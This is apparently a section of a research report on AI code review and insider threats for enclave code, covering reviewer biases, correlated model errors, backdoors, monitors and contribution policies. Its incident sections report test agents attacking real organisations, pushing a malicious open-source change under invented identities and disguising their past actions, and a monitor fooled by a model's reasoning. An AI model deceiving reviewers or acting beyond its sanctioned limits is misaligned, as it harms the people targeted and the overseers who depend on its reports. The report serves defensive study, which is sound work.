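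Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. In tests that varied only what the prompt said about the code's author, 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable. Half of all the functions were vulnerable, so flagging them at random would have given 50%.

This is a poor result, but the test was harsh. The models saw each function without the surrounding program and had at most ten words to explain their answers. An agent that can search a repository and run its code should do better. Still, the test roughly matches what a company does when it pastes a single function into a chat window and asks whether it is safe.

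### Wording and the verdict

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether changing only the text around a piece of code changes a model's verdict on it. When the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, the models' detection rate for C and C++ vulnerabilities was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. A warning that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach made almost no difference. A company that tells its AI reviewer to avoid holding up releases may therefore cause it to miss more vulnerabilities.

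Earlier verdicts mentioned in the prompt also affected the models' reviews. When the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the harmless ones, so it flagged more code without becoming more accurate. GPT-5.2 instead flagged about 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions after a "vulnerable" verdict. The verdicts had more effect on the detection of flaws that require reasoning about a program's behaviour than on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

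In real code review, the author of a change also writes much of the text that accompanies it. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI reviewers respond when that text is misleading. It reversed past fixes for known vulnerabilities, so that each new change put an old vulnerability back, and paired these changes with 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight review agents could read the whole repository before approving or rejecting each change. Their instructions didn't mention security.

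The strongest agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description. Weaker agents rejected less than 40% under the most effective kinds. Of the changes that GLM-5 approved under the kind of description where it did worst, it rejected more than 80% when the same code came with a different description. In general, agents were better at catching false descriptions they could check against the change itself than false ones that relied on something outside the repository.

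Melo and colleagues didn't test any harmless changes, so these rejection rates have no matching false-alarm rate, and an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The selection of changes also skews the comparison between models. The final set of 1,062 contains only changes that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in an earlier round, which guarantees that those two look weak and makes the set harder than average for the others. However, the original fixes are public, so the models may have recognised some of the vulnerabilities from their training data, which would make the set easier.

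Agents did worst at explaining memory errors, which matter most for enclave code in C. One such error, use-after-free, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejecting only 30% of the use-after-free changes, and GPT-5.5 only 20%. They often described the programming error correctly but left out what an attacker could do with it. The rejection still protects the program, but a hurried maintainer who reads only that the cleanup happens in the wrong order may overrule it.

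Melo and colleagues recommend that a review agent first list the claims in the description of a code change and then test each one against the code. A team could also have one reviewer judge the change without seeing the description, and compare the verdicts.

### Planted flaws

SEVRA-BENCH partly tests the third task, since somebody submits a known vulnerability and lies about it. Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly described the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, and every other agent did so in less than 10%. But the vulnerabilities were originally accidental, with only their descriptions designed to mislead, and each attempt was a single submission that could not be revised. The results may therefore overstate how well agents would detect a flaw that someone designed from the start to escape notice.

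Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tests whether AI agents can find backdoors that the software company hid in compiled programs of about 40 MB, such as web servers and login servers. The agents had standard reverse-engineering tools but no source code. To pass, an agent had to identify the backdoor and point to its location. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded 49% of the time, but Gemini also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, succeeded 46% of the time and raised no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

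The best result on Quesma's timeline rose quickly, from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and more capable models have come out since. Effort also mattered, since GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% at its ordinary setting. Quesma writes that its team hadn't expected AI agents to be able to do this at all.

Machine code is harder to read than source, so a reviewer with the source should find more than half of such backdoors. However, a backdoor is usually extra code with its own purpose, which a reviewer can notice. The flaw in the attestation example is one missing comparison, so the agent would have no suspicious instructions to find. Nobody seems to have measured how well AI reviewers detect deliberate omissions like this in enclave code.

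### When one model family writes and reviews

Organisations often protect sensitive code with a two-person rule: someone other than the author must approve each change before it takes effect. The rule guards against mistakes and against a single dishonest employee, but it depends on the reviewer being likely to notice what the author missed or concealed. If a coding agent writes a change and a model from the same family reviews it, the record lists an author and a reviewer even though both may rely on the same weights.

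The cost of this can be calculated. Count the writer's own checking as the first check and the review as the second, and suppose that each misses a share *p* of flaws. If the misses are independent, a share p² gets past both. If they have a correlation of ρ, then by the definition of correlation

ρ = (share missed by both − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

and rearranging gives

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

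If two checks each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the 0.04 for independent checks. All the figures in this table are illustrative and assume a 20% miss rate.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
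| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

The last column is the most relevant one for deciding whether a second check is worth having. At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of all flaws catches only 40% of the flaws that reach it.

The formula describes an average over accidental flaws, and a planted flaw isn't a random draw from those. In the extreme case, the writer and the reviewer are models with the same backdoor. If both read a file that contains the trigger, the review may add no protection against the dishonesty that the two-person rule was meant to stop.

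### How often models make the same mistakes

Models' errors are clearly correlated, although the measurements come from outside code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on public benchmarks and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. When both models were wrong, two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time, and a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for other shared characteristics, so a team can't count on avoiding shared errors by choosing the two best models.

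*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined confident mistakes on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered the same six incorrectly. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also sometimes shared a wrong answer that each repeated consistently when asked again. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. The sample was small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

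In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

A team using several AI reviewers doesn't have to follow the majority. It can investigate a change whenever any reviewer objects, so it would miss a bad change only if every reviewer did. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the legal questions. That is still far more than the roughly 0.003% expected if their errors had been independent and each model had been wrong half the time. Investigating every objection also creates more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 20% of harmless changes, and their errors are independent, together they would hold up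 36% of those changes.

These percentages mostly measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. If the models only judge whether code is vulnerable, yes or no, two wrong answers are always the same. ρ depends instead on how often both models are wrong on the same item, so none of these percentages can be used as ρ in the formula.

Sashiko's test comes closer, because it started with bugs that human reviewers had missed. Sashiko found 53.6% of them, which corresponds to the last column of the table, for human reviewers followed by an AI. Researchers could directly measure how much a second model from the same family adds by repeating the test with bugs that an AI writer and its own checks had missed.

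### Using a different model

The easiest change is to have another company's model do the review. This protects against a backdoor in one company's weights, since the other model is unlikely to have the same backdoor unless both learned it from the same poisoned public data. It probably helps less with ordinary mistakes. Churilov tested five models from four companies and found 104 package names that all five models invented, so models from different companies share errors in coding as well as on exams.

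A different kind of tool may be more independent than a different model, because compilers, test suites and fuzzers (tools that run a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs) make mistakes for different reasons from language models. While preparing the TDX source for Frama-C, a conventional analyser, Swidowski and colleagues noticed that the code gave only some pointers a starting value, and one of the three Spectre vulnerabilities came from a pointer without one. But every memory-safety error that Frama-C's proof tool itself reported was a false alarm.

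### Proving small components correct

Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that the code has a stated property for every possible input. The property might be that the loader's parser never reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the file. A model can write the proof because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any step that doesn't follow. An invalid proof is therefore rejected even if the writer and the AI reviewer share a blind spot.

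The weak point of a proof is the statement of the property being proved. Suppose a model proves that the key server releases the key to the weights only to enclaves with a valid hardware signature. The proof can be correct even if the server never compares the enclave's measurement with the approved one, because the statement doesn't require that check. A person should therefore write the statement or read it closely, which is much less work than reading the code and the proof.

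Formal verification is hard to extend beyond small components, as the TDX Module shows. Swidowski and colleagues call verifying its C code problematic because of how C handles memory and because the module works directly with the hardware. Ordinary proofs about source code also assume that the processor executes instructions in order, so they would have missed the three Spectre flaws. Each of the two functions involved in the takeover did its own checks, so ruling it out would have required proving a property of every sequence of interrupted calls. Swidowski and colleagues recommend a memory-safe language such as Rust as the more practical step and say it would have prevented several of the flaws they found.

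Proof is a better fit for the loader's parser and the key server's release decision, because both are short, have few connections to the hardware and do something people can describe in a few sentences.

### Having people read the files that matter

Human review remains practical if there is little to read. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one careful pass through the 34,862 lines added to the TDX Module would take about 174 hours, or more than four working weeks. A 2,000-line loader would take ten hours. The files to include in the review are the parser, the attestation check, the key server's policy, the list of dependencies and the build settings.

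Having less code to review helps every kind of reviewer. Swidowski and colleagues recommend that Intel let operators switch off unused TDX features for a whole machine and show that setting in the attestation report. At present, a flaw in the migration code can endanger customers who never migrate anything. An enclave team can likewise leave drivers and services that the loader doesn't use out of its own image.

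People also miss flaws, as they did with the kernel bugs in Sashiko's test, so it makes sense to use both human and AI review. A person who has just read an AI's approval may look less carefully, because people tend to stay close to the first judgement they hear. This tendency, called anchoring, was known in people long before Shahriar and colleagues tested it in models. Reviewers of the most sensitive files could record their own verdict before opening the AI's.

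Kernel developers disagree about whether an AI can count as a patch's second reviewer. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one participant objects to an AI tool adding the "Reviewed-by" tag to patches. The tag is a personal statement that a patch is sound, and the participant argues that a tool can't make one. Another replies that no written rule forbids it. For code that guards model weights, the objection is right for a more practical reason. A team can't know how much protection an AI's approval adds until someone has measured how often a model misses flaws introduced by models in its own family. Until then, the team should require a second human approval and let the AI reviewer block changes but not clear them for merging.

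## Who counts as an insider when a model writes the code

Companies require a second approval for code changes partly because the author may be dishonest. Security staff call an author who works for the company an insider, and they use measures such as background checks and restricted access to limit what insiders can do. These measures depend on knowing who the insiders are. When a model writes the code, people the company has never met can influence it, and the model may have its own account.

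### A definition written for people

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a standard definition of an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include a person who develops the organisation's products. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or understanding to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) has a very similar definition, which also covers malicious and unintentional harm.

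CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accidents. Malicious insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance. In a collusive threat, one or more malicious insiders work with an outsider. Third-party threats typically come from contractors and vendors who have some access but don't belong to the organisation.

CISA's definition of an insider applies only to people. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, also counts AI agents operating within a company as insiders. He argues that when something acts with valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake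 or a stolen account. SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, so it benefits from the wider definition, but the difficulty he describes is real.

### Applying the definition to coding assistants

The developer in the loader example who merges an assistant's faulty parser is an unwitting insider. If the developer read the code and missed the flaw, CISA would call it an accident. If the company requires developers to read AI-written code and this one didn't, it was negligence. Without such a rule, it is hard to call the developer negligent for ignoring one.

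An outsider doesn't become an insider by poisoning training data or registering a package name that the assistant invented, because nobody gave that person access. The attack isn't collusive either, since the developer doesn't know about it. The closest match is CISA's category of indirect third-party threats, which covers flaws in a system that expose an organisation to other people's actions. This category fits the assistant reasonably well, but not the person who exploits it, whom the organisation can't vet or dismiss.

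An employee of the assistant's vendor who tampers with the model or its extension is a third-party threat to the customer, much like a dishonest contractor. The customer can keep a particular contractor out of the building, but it usually doesn't know who can change the assistant.

An employee who deliberately plants a flaw and blames the assistant is an ordinary malicious insider, although the assistant changes how easily the company can prove that the employee planted it deliberately.

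A model isn't a person, so it falls outside the definition of an insider even when it has a login and permission to submit changes. Personal gain and grievance don't explain its behaviour, and a backdoored model advances the aims of whoever installed the backdoor. For access control, it makes sense to treat an agent's account like an insider's and give it as few permissions as possible. But a company can't discipline a model, so it has to decide which person is responsible for the model's work.

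### How much code the models write

In 2024, the developer usually decided line by line what to take from an assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how this changed at one laboratory. Staff used early chatbots to write snippets, which they copied into their editors. Agents later wrote and edited whole files, and now they run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

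Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman put OpenAI's share at roughly 80%, though he added that it is hard to know what share AI isn't writing.

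The companies don't necessarily count the same thing. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be too low, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files generated by other programs. Public claims can also be too high. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive and estimated that the company-wide average was closer to 50% of merged lines and that only a minority of teams reached 90%.

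All three companies sell coding assistants, and their own use is probably well above average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. In a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

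Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. The other 160 or so are still more than the original 100, although some are automatically generated. So people at Anthropic may not be writing much less code than before, but each is now responsible for about eight times as much, most of which they didn't write.

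### The argument that more people have an insider's power

None of these figures separates out enclave code, but they support an argument about it:

1. An enclave takes power away from the people who run the machine and leaves it with those who shape the measured code.
2. Coding assistants now shape much of that code.
3. Anyone who can influence an assistant gains some of this power without being hired.
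4. Therefore, more people now have power that used to belong only to insiders.

The claim about enclaves is well supported, because attestation identifies code without establishing that it is safe. But the claim describes a well-run system. If an administrator can still rewrite the key server's policy, the enclave has not removed the old insiders' power, and anyone who gains influence through an assistant becomes an additional insider.

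The claim about assistants is probably true of a whole enclave image but uncertain for the loader. The loader is short enough that a careful team could write it by hand, even at a company where models write most of the code. But the image usually also includes a Linux kernel, whose developers accept AI-assisted patches, and often an encryption library. OpenSSL (2026), which maintains one of the most widely used encryption libraries, reports that a growing share of proposed changes appear to come at least partly from AI models. Its engineers have also tried models for tedious work such as restructuring code. How many lines of a typical enclave image come from a model is unknown.

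The claim about influence is the weakest, because "some of this power" can mean very little. An employee knows the code and the reviewers, and can try again after a rejection. Someone who poisons a model's training data may never learn whether the poisoning had any effect, and nobody has shown that poisoning can produce a flaw tailored to one enclave program.

Attackers who have already broken into a company can use its coding assistants to extend their access. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) relays Google's description of a suspected North Korean group that used AI-assisted deception to get into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group reached internal code repositories and changed the configuration of the victims' own Claude Code so that it downloaded a backdoor. Permission to change a file thus became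 control of developers' machines. The case supports the argument only in part, since the group first had to get an insider's access by other means.

A poisoned model's broad influence can be hard to direct at one project. Suppose the model is used on a million projects and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising each. The attacker can expect about 100 successes, but the chance that a particular company's loader is among them is only 0.01%. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants one laboratory's weights, but a minor one for a criminal who will take any victim. It is also a smaller obstacle when many companies use the same component, because an attacker who gets a flaw into a popular kernel or encryption library doesn't need to know which enclave teams will include it in their images.

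A named person usually still approves each change, as Google says its engineers do. Approval is a real obstacle, but employees count as insiders even though their changes need it too. The more important question is whether approval means as much as it did when people wrote the code.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So reviewers were not simply approving everything, but review became a bottleneck that limited how much software the firms produced. The study doesn't measure how many security flaws got through review.

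Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck. Its automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is useful, but Claude also writes most of the code, so the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. A company short of human reviewers will be tempted to let the AI's approval replace a person's, and then the objection no longer holds.

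Employees can plant flaws with or without AI. The case collection of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon includes an insider who set a logic bomb, code that does damage when some condition is met, after receiving a smaller bonus. Another insider used one to take down a manufacturing plant. The concern with AI coding assistants is that they let additional people plant flaws. A company knows its employees' names and can check their backgrounds, and employees risk prosecution if caught. None of this holds for an anonymous person who publishes a package or a poisoned web page.

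The argument therefore holds in a modest form. People the company never hired can now affect measured code, but hardly any of them can do it as reliably as an employee with permission to merge changes. It is clearer to say they have some of an insider's power than to call them insiders, because a company that lists them as insiders may expect vetting to work on them.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

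The argument so far treats the assistant as a tool that people use, but in July 2026, agents under test tried to get malicious code into a real project without anyone directing them to. The fullest account is *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running the test.

AISI gave seven models a difficult hacking exercise on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

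In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

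The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their coding assistants to run malicious code. One person who suspected this opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It cautions that the events were few and occurred under very specific conditions. The models are not commercially available in those configurations, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The agents did not break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

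The exercise also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that its targets were real, and its evidence is mixed.

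The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5. That is nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often these models behave this way, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and agents that picked up an earlier agent's accounts were not independent of it.

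The agent resembled an insider at AISI, which had given it a machine and an internet connection that it used beyond what AISI intended. But it was an outsider to the open-source project, trying to deceive an insider, so this was not a case of a coding assistant sabotaging its own employer's program. These agents had also been instructed to break into something, unlike an agent asked to write a weight parser. The incident does show that a model can try to deceive a reviewer without being told to.

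The maintainer's refusal is evidence that human approval can stop such an agent. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer with eight times as much code to review would have less time to check each change.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

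The rate of six in 141,006 (about 0.004%) isn't comparable with AISI's ten in 122 (about 8%), because all of AISI's runs had internet access by design, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments are meant to have none. In the three incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left the connection open.

The incidents involved three models, all running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published the malicious Python package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was simulated. An internal research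 model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but later changed its view. Anthropic (2026) found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning, and were willing to take harmful actions to finish their task, which it calls recklessness. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may also have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

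The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

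Negligence is the CISA category that best fits these incidents. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, so there was no malice in CISA's sense, but they disregarded warnings that a careful employee would have heeded. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. A coding agent would fail in a similar way if it weakened a security check that was stopping it from finishing its task, after rationalising that this was only a test build.

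That kind of reasoning can also mislead a supervisor. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

None of these accounts mentions enclave code. AISI's account is the closest to the danger an enclave team faces, because an agent tried to get a malicious change into a program that other people use. In the North Korean case, the attackers turned developers' assistants against the developers' own cryptocurrency organisations, but the reported result was malware on the victims' systems, not a flaw in a program they shipped.

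### What an employee can deny

An employee who plants a flaw has always been able to call it a mistake. Now they can also blame the mistake on a coding assistant, which is believable because assistants often leave out security checks.

The growing amount of code makes such excuses harder to test, even if AI-written code is no worse than human code. Suppose a company finds ten accidental flaws and one planted flaw a year. Before investigating, the chance that a given flaw was deliberate is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the company merges eight times as much code with the same rate of accidents, it finds 80 accidental flaws and still one planted flaw, so the chance falls to 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. Investigating the author of every flaw was already unpleasant at 11 cases a year, and at 81 the company will probably investigate only the most suspicious flaws.

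Records of the assistant's sessions can help investigators. If the employee typed the flawed line and blamed the assistant, the record should show that the assistant didn't write it. If the assistant wrote the line, investigators can read what the employee asked for. But if the assistant made an ordinary mistake, the record can't show whether the employee missed it or noticed it and kept quiet. The records also need protection, as the attack on Cursor showed.

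A company can avoid the question of intent by making whoever submits a change responsible for all of it. Developers then can't excuse a flaw by blaming the assistant, which gives them a good reason to read what it wrote. But an honest developer may be blamed for a flaw that a stranger planted through the model. The rule is fair only if developers have time to review the code properly, and a company that expects eight times the output may not give them enough.

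### Contribution rules and labels

Open-source projects have had to answer the same question about contributors they don't employ. Their answers matter to enclave teams, who often build on open-source software.

OpenSSL has one of the stricter policies among projects that accept AI-written code. Anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must add an "Assisted-by" label that names the tool and the model, and must sign a new contributor agreement. The human contributor must have read, understood and tested everything submitted, and is responsible for it.

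OpenSSL says it introduced the new contributor agreement mainly because of copyright. The old one assumed that the contributor was the author, but in most countries nobody holds copyright in work generated entirely by AI. The new agreement also has contributors state that they have reviewed and understood the AI's output. A false statement would breach a signed agreement, which may deter a contributor who uses their real name but not one who uses a false name.

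Trusted Firmware hosts low-level software for Arm processors, including the enclave operating system OP-TEE. Its *AI Policy* (2025), last revised in June 2026, allows AI-assisted code and recommends, but does not require, an "Assisted-by" label. The policy deals mostly with licences and third-party copyright, and leaves other contribution rules to the individual projects. The OpenInfra Foundation, whose projects include the container software Kata Containers, requires a human in the loop and holds people accountable for what they submit.

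Other projects refuse AI-written code. Cloud Hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines, declined it in 2025. *LLM POLICY* (2026, revised 26 June) from NLnet Labs, which makes software for the internet's naming system, requires a human author for all code and documentation. It allows one exception, for a fix that a model suggests as part of a vulnerability or bug report.

| Project | Is AI-written code allowed? | Label | Who answers for the code |
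|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Requested | The person who submits it |
| OpenSSL | Yes | Required for non-trivial use | The person who submits it |
| Trusted Firmware | Yes | Recommended | Depends on the individual project |
| OpenInfra | Yes | Encourages openness about tools | The person who submits it |
| NLnet Labs | No, apart from fixes suggested in bug reports | None needed | The human author |

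A label records which model the contributor said they used. If someone later discovers that the model has a backdoor, the project can list the labelled changes and review them again. Reviewers can also use the label as a reason to check for mistakes that models commonly make.

A label disclosing AI help doesn't show which lines the model wrote or whether anyone read them carefully, and a missing label shows even less. Suppose 80 of 100 changes had AI help and the contributors labelled 60 of them. Half of the 40 unlabelled changes would then have had AI help. Contributors also have a reason to leave the label off, because Barrak and colleagues found that reviewers merged openly agent-made changes less often.

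OpenSSL's exemption for trivial help is reasonable for copyright but less so for security. Contributors don't have to declare that a tool completed a single line, but one line can turn off a compiler's safety checks or skip the comparison with an approved measurement. Requiring a label for every completed line would be impractical, because many developers would then label everything and reviewers would learn nothing from the label.

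Labels on AI-written code cannot expose a dishonest contributor. Someone who plants a flaw can leave the label off to avoid attention, or add it to a handwritten flaw so that the model gets the blame. A ban on AI-written code has the same weakness, because it depends on contributors admitting they used AI.

A company can track AI-written code from its own staff more reliably than a public project can track it from strangers, because the company can give each coding agent a separate account. The system then records the agent's changes automatically, and nobody has to remember to label them. This works only for agents that submit their own changes. If a developer copies code from a chat window and submits it as their own work, the record will show only a human author.
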